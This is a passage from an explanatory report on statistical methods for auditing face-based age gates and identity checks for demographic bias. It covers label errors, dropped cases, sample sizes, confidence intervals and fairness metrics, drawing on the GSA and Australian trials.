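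The ranges are so wide that Marmot could have refused 6 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another and still have counted as equitable. Only 576 participants were in the darkest skin category, and their refusal rates with Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog were also close to the upper limit. There is fairly strong evidence that Dingo has a problem, but much weaker evidence that the others have none.

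In NIST's 2019 tests on stored photographs, the best face matching algorithms rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of same-person pairs. Three of the GSA's five products use algorithms that NIST has tested, yet the best of the five refused 10.5 per cent of genuine people. Much of the difference probably comes from the document checks, the liveness checks and the quality of pictures people take at home. The preliminary results don't show how much, because they don't separate the causes. A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that a final report, expected in 2025, would analyse every step (*GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech*, 2024).

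The study has its own gaps. It recruited people through community outreach, social media and survey panels, and anyone without an identity document or a suitable phone could not take part. It did not report how often the products accepted impostors, so Marmot's low refusal rate might partly reflect lax checking. Participants never learned whether they had passed. In real use, a person whose first selfie fails can often move to a brighter room and try again, so the share finally locked out may be lower than 10.5 per cent.

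### Australia's 2025 trial

Australia tested age checks shortly before it barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The government chose the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS) to run the trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The tests of facial age estimation used school students and "mystery shoppers", volunteers who use a service as ordinary customers would. Most of the data came from the schools, so the trial had many more teenagers than a typical study.

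The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) lists results by true age. This table shows the share of tests in which six products together judged the person to be 16 or over, apparently with no age buffer.

| True age | Tests | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
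| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 94% |
| 20 | 1,174 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 99% |

Publishing the results for each age was useful because a pooled figure would have depended heavily on the ages of the people tested. The sample has few 15-year-olds, who are the hardest children to detect as under 16. Pooling all the tests of under-16s gives a wrongful admission rate of 43 per cent, but equal numbers of 13-, 14- and 15-year-olds would give 57 per cent. The wrongful refusal rate also depends heavily on age. It is 5 per cent for everyone aged 16 and over in the sample, but 11 per cent for the 16- and 17-year-olds.

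The dip at 19 is odd, since 19-year-olds should pass more easily than 18-year-olds. This may be because the organisers left out a product's results at any age where it had fewer than 20 tests, so different columns of their table may cover different mixes of products. The 19-year-olds may also include more mystery shoppers, who used the software in less controlled conditions than the students did.

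Some of the written findings don't match the tables. The text gives wrongful refusal rates at the 16-plus gate of 8.5 per cent for 16-year-olds and 2.6 per cent for 17-year-olds, while the table has 13.9 and 8.7 per cent. The text also describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" by the 13-plus gate, but in the table 11-year-olds passed 47 per cent of tests and 12-year-olds passed 63 per cent. Anyone using the trial should start from the tables. The organisers say that operators need a buffer of two or three years and a second check for people inside it, which is the right conclusion from these numbers.

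There is less evidence on demographic groups. The organisers compared three bands of skin tone and found mean absolute errors of 2.55 years for the lightest, 2.60 for the middle band and 3.01 for the darkest, which supplied only about a tenth of the tests. They judged these differences acceptable, although the middle band had the lowest accuracy percentage. If the bands contained different mixes of ages, that alone could have changed their order. Elsewhere in the same document, the Age Check Certification Scheme reports more false positives for people with darker skin.

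The organisers of the Age Assurance Technology Trial acknowledged that vendors had too little training data for Indigenous Australians and that the trial's own samples of them were inadequate. The trial's main report, *Part A*, nevertheless says there was "no substantial difference in the outcomes for First Nations and Torres Strait Islander Peoples". A sample too small to detect a difference can't support that statement. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's raw data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. The published report did not break down accuracy by background, although the raw data contained the information.

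Tony Allen, who directed the trial, replied that his team had helped the Guardian's journalists understand the data, and that "we did not report on every aspect of what could be derived". He said the team had released the data partly to encourage such analyses. This is a fair defence of the trial's openness, since nobody could have checked its claims without the released files, but a weaker defence of the sentence about First Nations people that the team chose to publish in the main report.

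Other critics went further. A member of the trial's board resigned in protest. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, concluded from its own analysis that the trial had found no system good enough for real use and had no evidence about disabled people. Biometric Update defends the trial as a survey of what is possible and suggests that people worried about bias look to NIST instead. NIST's results are more precise, but its demographic comparison covers six regions of birth, none of them Australia, so they can't establish whether the systems are biased against Indigenous Australians.

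### Errors in the reference label

Every test compares the software's output with a reference label, the age or identity the tester treats as true. Even a few wrong labels can distort the measured error rate, because the errors an audit looks for are rare.

Suppose an age gate admits 1 per cent of 17-year-olds and 90 per cent of adults. If 2 per cent of the test subjects recorded as 17 are really adults, the measured rate of wrongful admission will be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 2.8 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent wrongful admissions are adults whom the software judged correctly. If the share of wrong records is 0.5 per cent in one group and 4 per cent in another, the measured rates will be 1.4 and 4.6 per cent, a threefold gap even though the software performs the same on both groups.

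This is likely to happen because the quality of birth records varies between countries and communities. Officials often record 1 January for people who don't know their date of birth, and families may know only the year. Even small errors matter near a threshold. At the gate from the start of this section, which admits 10 per cent of 16-year-olds and 30 per cent of 17-year-olds, the measured rate for 17-year-olds would fall to 20 per cent if half of them were really 16.

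Some people also have a reason to give a false age. In the Aadhaar study, the label was the declared date of birth, which is the record the software is supposed to check. Software trained on such records learns to reproduce them, including any false dates that are common in the training data. Athar and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by the source of each date of birth, such as a birth certificate or the person's own statement. They also suggest checking whether a person's records are consistent over time.

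A single wrong label can distort the result for a small group. In a public collection of photographs of 82 people that Athar and colleagues used, the only picture in the 60 to 65 age band was wrongly labelled, which made the software appear to underestimate ages in that band by 14 years.

Some collections include the ages that human viewers guessed as well as true ages. On one of them, Athar and colleagues measured the software's average error as 4.75 years against true ages and 4.22 years against guesses. Software that learned from photographs seems to share some of people's misjudgements, so a tester who scores it against guesses will miss the errors they share. For example, if viewers and software both take tall or heavily built boys for adults, the tester will miss an error that an age gate has to avoid.

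In face recognition, each test photograph is labeled with a person's identity. If one person appears in a database under two names, the software will correctly match the photographs, and the tester will record a false match. If the actual false match rate is 1 in 100,000, one such error in every 100,000 pairs labeled as different people doubles the measured rate. Putting two people's photographs under one name adds false non-matches. Before reporting a gap in rare errors, a tester should look at the photographs behind them, starting with the pairs that have the most surprising scores.

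### Dropped cases

Testers often remove cases where the software produced no answer. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 adults from each of two groups, the camera fails more often for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unusable image | 20 | 150 |
| Refused after an age estimate | 49 | 34 |
| Refusal rate among usable images | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Share who did not get in | 6.9% | 18.4% |

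The gate seems slightly better for group B when the unusable images are left out, but adults in group B fail to get in almost three times as often when they are included. Some systems admit people when a check is inconclusive, so a minor with an inconclusive result is wrongly admitted. The tester has to find out whether the system admits or refuses people after an inconclusive check and count those results accordingly.

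Researchers often remove photographs in which their software can't find a face. Athar and colleagues, for example, filtered such photographs out of the public collections. That is reasonable for comparing age estimates, but an operator also has to deal with the people whose faces the software can't find.

People who give up halfway are harder to classify. Fatima and colleagues excluded everyone who quit the GSA study before finishing all five products, whether for technical or personal reasons. They acknowledge that people who finished may be more comfortable with the technology, so the true refusal rates may be higher. If older people or people with cheap phones quit more often, the published comparison between groups is also too favourable.

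A tester who knows how many people gave up can at least calculate how much they could change the refusal rate. Suppose n people start, the gate refuses e of them, and d leave without a result. The true refusal rate then lies between e ÷ n and (e + d) ÷ n. For example, if 1,000 people from one group start, 200 leave and the gate refuses 80 of the remaining 800, the rate among those who finished is 10 per cent, but the rate for everyone could be between 8 and 28 per cent. A five-point gap between this group and another would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

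Test results can also leave out whole products. The Australian trial's table for the 16-plus gate omits two providers because their "consistent poor performance" was "unfairly skewing the results". An average without them describes only the better products, and a platform that had bought software from either provider could not tell from the table how many 13-year-olds it was letting in.

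## Defining groups and sizing the sample

In the General Services Administration's study, the product code-named Dingo refused too many Black participants and too many participants with the darkest skin. These groups must overlap heavily, so the results don't show whether the refusals were caused by dark skin in poor light or by something else that many Black participants share. An auditor has to decide how to sort people into groups before recruiting anyone, because the choice can change the finding and determines the sample size.

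### Ethnicity, birthplace and skin tone

The simplest way to define groups is to ask people to describe their own ethnicity. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) point out that ethnic categories change over time, differ between countries and may not cover the full range of human faces.

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which works only for countries with little recent migration from other continents. That rules out the United States, Britain and France, so a Black woman born in Birmingham belongs to none of NIST's groups. The groups are also broad. People born in Nigeria may be Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or another ethnicity, and NIST merges them with people from Ghana, Senegal and other countries to get a large enough sample.

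Skin tone is a physical property, but common ways of recording it are poor. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies people by how easily they burn and tan. Dermatologists created it in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients, and added two types for darker skin in 1988. Howard and colleagues compared it with readings from a colormeter, a handheld device that measures skin colour under its own light, for 345 volunteers. Fitzpatrick type explained 48 per cent of the variation in measured lightness, while whether a volunteer identified as Black or White explained 72 per cent.

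Estimating skin tone from ordinary photographs is no more reliable. The same person's apparent lightness varied between photographs by 38 or 39 units on average, about three times the difference between the averages for Black and White volunteers. The photographs were all taken in one building with standard office lighting, but with different cameras and on different dates. When the researchers used a single camera and corrected for a grey background, lightness measured from the photographs agreed closely with the colormeter readings.

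Howard and colleagues showed how bad measurements can produce a false conclusion. They simulated face-matching scores that depended on sex, age and true skin lightness but not on race, and ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to select the relevant factors. When skin lightness was measured with a colormeter, the procedure wrongly selected race in 16.5 per cent of runs. When lightness was estimated from uncontrolled photographs, it selected race in 99.6 per cent of runs and lightness in only 29.2 per cent. Because race is correlated with skin tone, it supplied information that the noisy measurements had lost.

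Many recent studies use the Monk scale, which has ten skin colours. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) found that people's ratings of their own skin matched colormeter measurements more closely on this scale than on Fitzpatrick's. But White volunteers rated themselves about one step lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin tone. When volunteers rated photographs of other people, the gap grew to two steps and appeared among raters of every ethnicity. The photographs showed only eight people, so the size of this second gap is uncertain.

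Agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which at least two of three observers agreed on the skin tone in 93 to 96 per cent of images. The raters in Cook and colleagues' study also agreed closely, but they shared the same bias.

The best way to group people depends on the type of error being measured. Howard and colleagues cite one study in which skin tone did not explain African Americans' higher false match rate, and another in which poor images of people with less reflective skin better explained a higher false non-match rate. An auditor of a watchlist should therefore start with ethnicity or ancestry, while an auditor of a selfie check should also measure skin tone, preferably with an instrument.

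### Why combinations run out of people first

An access control system can have the same error rate for men and women, and for old and young people, but a higher rate for older women. Suppose it wrongly refuses 15 per cent of older women and of younger men, but 5 per cent of younger women and of older men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10 per cent for each sex and each age group, so the difference appears only when the results are broken down by sex and age together.

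Each characteristic used to define a group makes the group smaller. If 13 per cent of a random sample of 4,000 people are Black, half of those are women and 15 per cent of those women are over 65, the sample will include about 39 older Black women. Fatima and colleagues had almost 4,000 participants, but too few gave their gender as "Other" to analyse as a group. The Aadhaar test set included only 26 transgender people.

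If a random sample would contain too few people from small groups, the remedy is to recruit more of them, then weight the results when calculating the overall error rate. Athar and colleagues advise identity programmes to "sample for the subgroups you intend to audit".

*meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing subgroups, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics they combine. These limits avoid noisy results, but they can hide failures in the groups they exclude. An audit that uses them should list the excluded groups, or readers may assume that those groups had no problem.

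Another approach multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the objection that this plays down harm to small groups. A 40-point gap for 1 per cent of the population gets the same score as a 0.8-point gap for half of it.

### How many people each group needs

If a system's true error rate for a group is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n people from that group is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a tester who sees no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 300 people, that limit is about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 people from the group, with no errors.

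Even a gate well within the limit will often fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of checking 3,000 people without an error. A test that allows one error needs about 4,700 people.

When there are a few errors, the textbook 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is now the measured rate. It works badly for rare errors. Two errors among 200 people give an interval from −0.4 to 2.4 per cent, and no errors give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

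(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96. For two errors among 200 people, the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.6 per cent.

Comparing two groups takes more people. To have an 80 per cent chance (called 80 per cent power) of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

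| Rates to tell apart | People per group | Expected errors in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 | 22 and 45 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

Detecting that one group's error rate is double another's takes roughly 40 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, however rare errors are. If one group is hard to recruit, enlarging the other helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited comparison group whose error rate is 3 per cent, a tester would need about 490 people from a group whose rate is 6 per cent.

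Some groups are too small to provide evidence of unfairness, however a system treats them. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects half of all applicants, a disadvantage to a group of ten can be statistically significant only if the system rejects at least nine of them. If it rejects 90 per cent of all applicants, a disadvantage to a group of fewer than 35 can't be significant even if the system rejects every member.

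Error rates are also hard to compare between groups when a live system makes few errors. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were for Black people, and the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If a fifth of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, their false alert rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 150 times everyone else's.

### Millions of comparisons from a few thousand people

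These formulas assume independent observations, but a second photograph of the same person adds less information than a photograph of someone new. If a tester takes m photographs of each person, and the errors on one person's photographs have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of photographs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten photographs each of 300 people and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 photographs provide about as much information as 545 independent ones.

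Face matching makes the problem worse because every comparison involves two people. One photograph each of 2,000 people gives almost two million different-person pairs, and each person appears in 1,999 of them. Someone with an easily confused face can cause many of the false matches. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of the measured false match rate for G people:

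2V ÷ (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C ÷ (G(G − 1))

V is the variance of a single comparison, and C is the covariance between two comparisons that share a person. Doubling the number of people cuts the first term to about a quarter but the second only to about half, so the second usually accounts for most of the total in a large test.

Suppose one person in 20 falsely matches 1.05 per cent of strangers, and everyone else matches 0.05 per cent. The average false match rate is 0.1 per cent. Treating the two million pairs as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.096 to 0.104 per cent. The correct interval is about 0.08 to 0.12 per cent, as wide as it would be for 100,000 independent comparisons.

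A tester can estimate the uncertainty in an error rate by resampling people, a method called the bootstrap. The computer draws 2,000 people at random from the original 2,000, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the error rate, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

One common version of the bootstrap draws people, then includes all their comparisons with everyone in the original sample. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this underestimates the variance of the false match rate, because it resamples only one side of each pair. In a large sample, the resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be. The vertex bootstrap and the double-or-nothing bootstrap give better estimates. The first uses only comparisons between people who were both drawn. The second gives each person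 a random weight of 0 or 2 and multiplies the two weights for each pair.

Every version of resampling fails when errors are very rare, since resampling a test with no false matches always gives an error rate of zero. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval in which n is the equivalent number of independent comparisons. If there are no false matches, they set n to half the number of people, which is the number of pairs that can be formed without using anyone twice. For 2,000 people, this gives an upper limit of about 0.4 per cent, even after two million comparisons without a false match. That limit is very cautious, but it shows why an audit should report the number of people as well as the number of comparisons.

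### False findings among dozens of groups

NIST's one-to-one table covers 50 groups. If the system treated them all equally and an auditor tested each at the 5 per cent level, two or three would appear to differ by chance. For independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent.

Comparing the best and worst groups can also make chance differences look like real ones. If 50 groups of equal size each had an expected ten errors, the group with the fewest would typically have about four and the group with the most about 18. The comparison could then show a more than fourfold gap even though the system's underlying error rate was the same for every group.

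The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 groups, each test uses a level of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Distinguishing an error rate of 3 per cent from one of 6 per cent then takes about 1,600 people per group instead of 750.

Fatima and colleagues used a less wasteful method that allows for overlapping groups. They resampled participants along with their ethnicity, age, sex and skin tone, recorded the largest change in any group's error rate each time, and used the distribution of those largest changes to set one margin for all groups. They took the 97.5th percentile of the absolute changes, although the 95th would have matched their stated 95 per cent level. This choice makes the method slightly less likely to classify a product as inequitable.

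All corrections for statistical noise reduce false alarms but miss more real gaps. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a summary score that counts only the part of each group's disparity that exceeds its statistical uncertainty, then averages over all groups. This stops noise in small groups from looking like discrimination. But a group of 30 people can have a severe disparity and still add nothing to the score, so a low score is weak evidence of equal treatment.

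An auditor can avoid part of this trade-off by choosing a few priority groups in advance, based on earlier failures, and testing those with full statistical power. A surprising gap in any other group is a reason to recruit more people from that group and test again.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

A small group's measured rate is noisy, but results from other groups give some idea of what to expect. Partial pooling combines the two sources. A simple version is

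pooled estimate = (k + mq) ÷ (n + m)

Here k is the number of errors among the group's n people, q is the overall error rate, and m determines how strongly the estimate moves towards q. The estimate is the same as if the tester had added m imaginary people with error rate q to the group. In practice, testers can use a statistical model to choose m based on how much the groups' error rates differ.

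Suppose the overall refusal rate is 5 per cent and m is 100. For a group with 160 refusals among 2,000 people, pooling changes the estimated rate only from 8 to 7.9 per cent. For a group of 40 older Black women with eight refusals, it changes the estimate from 20 to 9.3 per cent. On average across many groups, the pooled estimates will usually be closer to the truth. But if the gate refuses one in five older Black women, the pooled estimate for them is less than half the true rate. Eight refusals among 40 people is already strong evidence that the group's true rate is above 5 per cent, since a group with a true rate of 5 per cent would have eight or more refusals less than once in 1,000 times.

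A better model predicts each group's error rate from its ethnicity, sex and age, then pulls the group's estimate towards that prediction instead of the overall average. This pooling can still hide a failure that affects only a particular combination of these traits, which is the kind of failure auditors examine combinations to find. An audit should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

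Estimates for small groups also depend on the starting assumption, or prior. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes using a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice, to make these estimates more stable. By default, Ferrara and colleagues use one that treats every error rate as equally likely before testing. If none of 20 people are refused, this prior gives an estimated refusal rate of 4.5 per cent, far too high for a gate that normally refuses one person in 1,000. For rare errors, the prior should come from earlier tests of similar systems.

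### When the operator holds no demographic data

Most websites don't know their visitors' ethnicity, and some operators aren't allowed to ask. US lenders, for example, generally can't collect applicants' race except for mortgages. An operator can still run a voluntary survey after the check, but the people it refused may be the least willing to answer.

Suppose a gate refuses 5 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, and 30 per cent of admitted people in each group answer a survey. If 10 per cent of refused people in group A answer but only 5 per cent in group B, the survey will show refusal rates of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, almost hiding the gap. The operator knows how many people it refused overall, so it can give refused people's answers more weight. That corrects for refused people answering less often than admitted people, but not for refused people in group B answering less often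 than those in group A.

A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data instead. The operator sends a list of outcomes to the third party, which links them to ethnicity records and returns only totals. The General Services Administration's study divided its data in a similar way. Participants reported their demographics to the agency, vendors had to delete all data within 24 hours, and the university researchers received records without identifying details. But if the third party withholds small totals to protect privacy, the results again omit the rarest demographic combinations.

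The remaining option is to guess. The usual American method combines a surname with an address. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and the rest are White, and that a given neighbourhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black people and 4 in 10,000 of its White people. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is

(0.6 × 1) ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 27%

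The method would therefore label a Black resident with this name as White. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the method mislabels 15.1 per cent of Florida voters and often labels members of minorities in affluent areas as White. In small-business lending, such errors distorted measured gaps in approval rates by up to 43 per cent.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names. Their sample was 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The method correctly labelled 65 per cent of the 433,825 Black voters and labelled 140,072 of them as White. They describe its accuracy for Black voters as 73.9 per cent, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

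Mislabelling mixes the groups, which usually shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose a gate refuses 10 per cent of Black people and 5 per cent of everyone else. With North Carolina's labels, the refusal rate would be 8.7 per cent for people labelled Black and 5.5 per cent for people labelled White. The measured gap would be about 3 percentage points instead of 5.

Labelling errors can also inflate a gap. Xin and colleagues found that car insurance premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters using self-reported race, but $3.42 higher using guessed race. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but both prices and labelling errors varied by postal area. At a face-based gate, mixing will probably have the larger effect if the errors come from the face itself, but guessed labels could exaggerate the gap if refusals depend on something linked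 to neighbourhood, such as the quality of people's phones.

Counting each person as a fraction of each group, such as 27 per cent Black, avoids assigning anyone to a single group, but it has its own bias. In the loan data analysed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), this method understated the gap between groups, while assigning each person to one group tended to overstate it.

Labels that software infers from faces carry an extra risk, because that software and the access system may fail on the same people. An auditor who used the worst product in *Gender Shades* to label people by sex would have counted about a third of darker-skinned women as men.

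An operator doesn't need to label individuals correctly if it can estimate each group's share of the people refused and admitted. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) develops this approach, which can also protect individual privacy. In a simple version, suppose the method labels 65 per cent of Black people and 7 per cent of others as Black, as in North Carolina. If it labels 24 per cent of refused people as Black, the true share is about

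(0.24 − 0.07) ÷ (0.65 − 0.07) = 29%

This works only if the labelling error rates are the same among refused people as in the population used to measure them. The operator can check this by asking a sample of its users, both refused and admitted, to state their ethnicity, then comparing their answers with the guesses.

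## Comparing groups and judging the gap

Once an audit has estimated an error rate and a margin of error for each group, the operator or regulator has to decide whether the differences are real, how large they are, and whether they do enough harm to justify changing or withdrawing the system.

### Separating a gap from chance

Two groups will almost never have the same measured error rate, even if the system treats them identically. Schuckers (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, simulated how the margin of error depends on the number of people, the number of attempts, the correlation between attempts, the underlying error rate and the number of groups. For two groups with rare, independent errors, there is a simple approximation. If the groups had x₁ and x₂ errors, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of their rates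 runs from the measured ratio divided by k to the measured ratio times k, where

k = e^(1.96√(1/x₁ + 1/x₂))

If two groups of equal size have 40 and 20 errors, the ratio is 2 and the interval runs from 1.2 to 3.4. The interval excludes 1, so the gap is probably real. But if the operator decided before the test to tolerate a ratio of up to 1.5, the result is inconclusive, because the true ratio could be on either side of that limit. The tester then needs to test more people. With 400 and 200 errors, the interval would run from 1.7 to 2.4, and the system would clearly fail. The operator needs a limit as well as a significance test because in a very large test, even a ratio of 1.02 can be statistically significant.

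### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measures of a gap are the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, the ratio between them, and the highest rate on its own. A fourth divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which for K groups is

(e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K)

The table applies these measures to three invented face matching systems. The error rates are false matches per 100,000 pairs.

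| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Group C | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Group D | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Worst group | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Difference | 7 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Ratio | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

System X makes fewer errors than System Y for every group. The difference between its groups is also smaller, and its worst group has a lower error rate. But System X looks much less fair by the ratio and by the geometric mean, so a buyer who relied on either of those measures would choose the system that is worse for every group.

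Systems X and Z show how fragile the ratio is. Z's ratio is ten times X's only because Z's error rate for group A is so low. If the tester compared a million pairs from group A, a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 means one false match, and a second would halve the ratio to 40. The geometric mean draws on all the groups, so one very low rate affects it less, but it can't be used when a group has no errors because it is then zero. In that case the tester can replace the group's zero rate with an upper limit, such as 0.1 per cent if there were no errors among 3,000 people. A group with a rate of 0.4 per cent then probably has an error rate at least four times as high.

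The difference has the opposite weakness, since it looks small when errors are rare. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports that at one threshold an Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men in the same age range. The difference is only 0.06 percentage points, although the ratio is more than 15. The worst-group rate doesn't measure a gap, because a system with a rate of 8 for every group would get the same result as X.

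Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend the ratio unless an application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They point out that a limit on the ratio also restricts the difference, while a limit on the difference may allow a very large ratio. They also asked five research teams that had used one of the two measures why they chose it. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers did.

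There is a good case for using the ratio when errors are rare, but its value depends on whether the tester counts wrongful refusals or correct admissions. If a gate wrongly refuses 1 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, the ratio of refusals is 2, while the ratio of correct admissions, 99 to 98 per cent, is 1.01. A vendor can report the more flattering ratio without giving a false number. The difference is one percentage point either way. An audit should therefore publish the rates, along with both the difference and the ratio.

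### Scores that summarise many groups

NIST compared ways of summarising these gaps in a 2022 report, IR 8429. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. Corsight announced at the time that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across the Black and white test groups. Its false match score across all groups was 20.63, so equal rates in a few groups are weak evidence of equal rates in the rest.

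NIST now publishes several measures side by side. One divides the worst rate by the ordinary average, which avoids the problem with zeros but can never exceed the number of groups, because a very high rate also raises the average. Another measures the typical distance from the geometric mean X:

(1 ÷ K) × Σ|log₁₀(e ÷ X)|

For System X the result is 0.30, which means that a typical group's rate is about double or half the geometric mean.

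NIST also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. The version in Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, is

G = [K ÷ (K − 1)] × Σ|eᵢ − eⱼ| ÷ (2K × Σeᵢ)

The sum in the numerator covers every pair of groups, counted in both directions. G is 0 when all rates are equal and 1 when one group has all the errors. Systems X, Y and Z score 0.61, 0.19 and 0.33. Some researchers leave out the first factor, which would lower X's score to 0.46. Readers therefore can't compare Gini scores from different reports without checking that they use the same formula.

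Three further measures each combine false matches and false non-matches into one score. In the formulas, D, R and G are the difference, ratio and Gini coefficient. The subscripts M and N stand for false matches and false non-matches, and α is the weight on false matches.

| Measure | Formula | Score with no gaps | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness discrepancy rate | 1 − [αD_M + (1 − α)D_N] | 1 | Nearly ignores false matches |
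| Inequity rate | R_M^α × R_N^(1 − α) | 1 | Has no upper limit and fails if a group has no errors |
| GARBE | αG_M + (1 − α)G_N | 0 | Changes when the tester merges groups |

Tiago de Freitas Pereira and Sébastien Marcel proposed the fairness discrepancy rate in *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) to judge every group at the same threshold. NIST proposed the inequity rate in 2021. Howard and colleagues then tested both measures on 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 study and proposed GARBE, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability.

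They found that more than 95 per cent of fairness discrepancy rates lay between 0.9 and 1, because false match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates. In one of their examples, false match rates range from 0.001 to 0.05 per cent and false non-match rates from 1.29 to 6.54 per cent. With equal weights, the fairness discrepancy rate is 0.9735. Removing the fiftyfold gap in false matches would raise it only to 0.9738, but would reduce the inequity rate from 15.9 to 2.3. For false matches to account for half of a typical fairness discrepancy rate, their weight, α, had to be about 0.99.

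GARBE avoids these problems, but testers can manipulate it. Howard and colleagues give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two groups leaves two groups with 10 errors each, and the coefficient drops to 0. They recommend that testers always publish how they defined the groups and how large each was.

Uniformly bad software can score well on any of these measures. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, point out that a system that accepts every pair of faces is perfectly fair by such measures. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, found a milder case when they asked multimodal models to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. They set each model's threshold so that its false match and false non-match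 rates were equal. These rates were 5 per cent for FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised for faces, and 34 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B. FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference between ethnic groups, but Qwen2-VL-2B had the better Gini coefficient, 0.059 against 0.092.

Howard and colleagues compare accuracy and fairness together, and discard any algorithm that another one beats on both. This left nine of their 126 algorithms. Among the nine, didiglobalface-001 wrongly rejected 0.22 per cent of genuine pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54, while intellifusion-001 rejected 0.38 per cent and had a GARBE of 0.37. The buyer still has to choose between them.

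### The international standard

The international standard for these comparisons is ISO/IEC 19795-10, which ISO/IEC (2024) published in October. It compares two groups by the difference and ratio of their error rates. For more than two, it uses the Gini coefficient and the worst rate relative to the geometric mean. Combined scores such as GARBE appear only in an annex that imposes no requirements. Vemury and Howard reported in 2022 that the drafters had deprecated such scores and hadn't decided how to handle groups with no errors.

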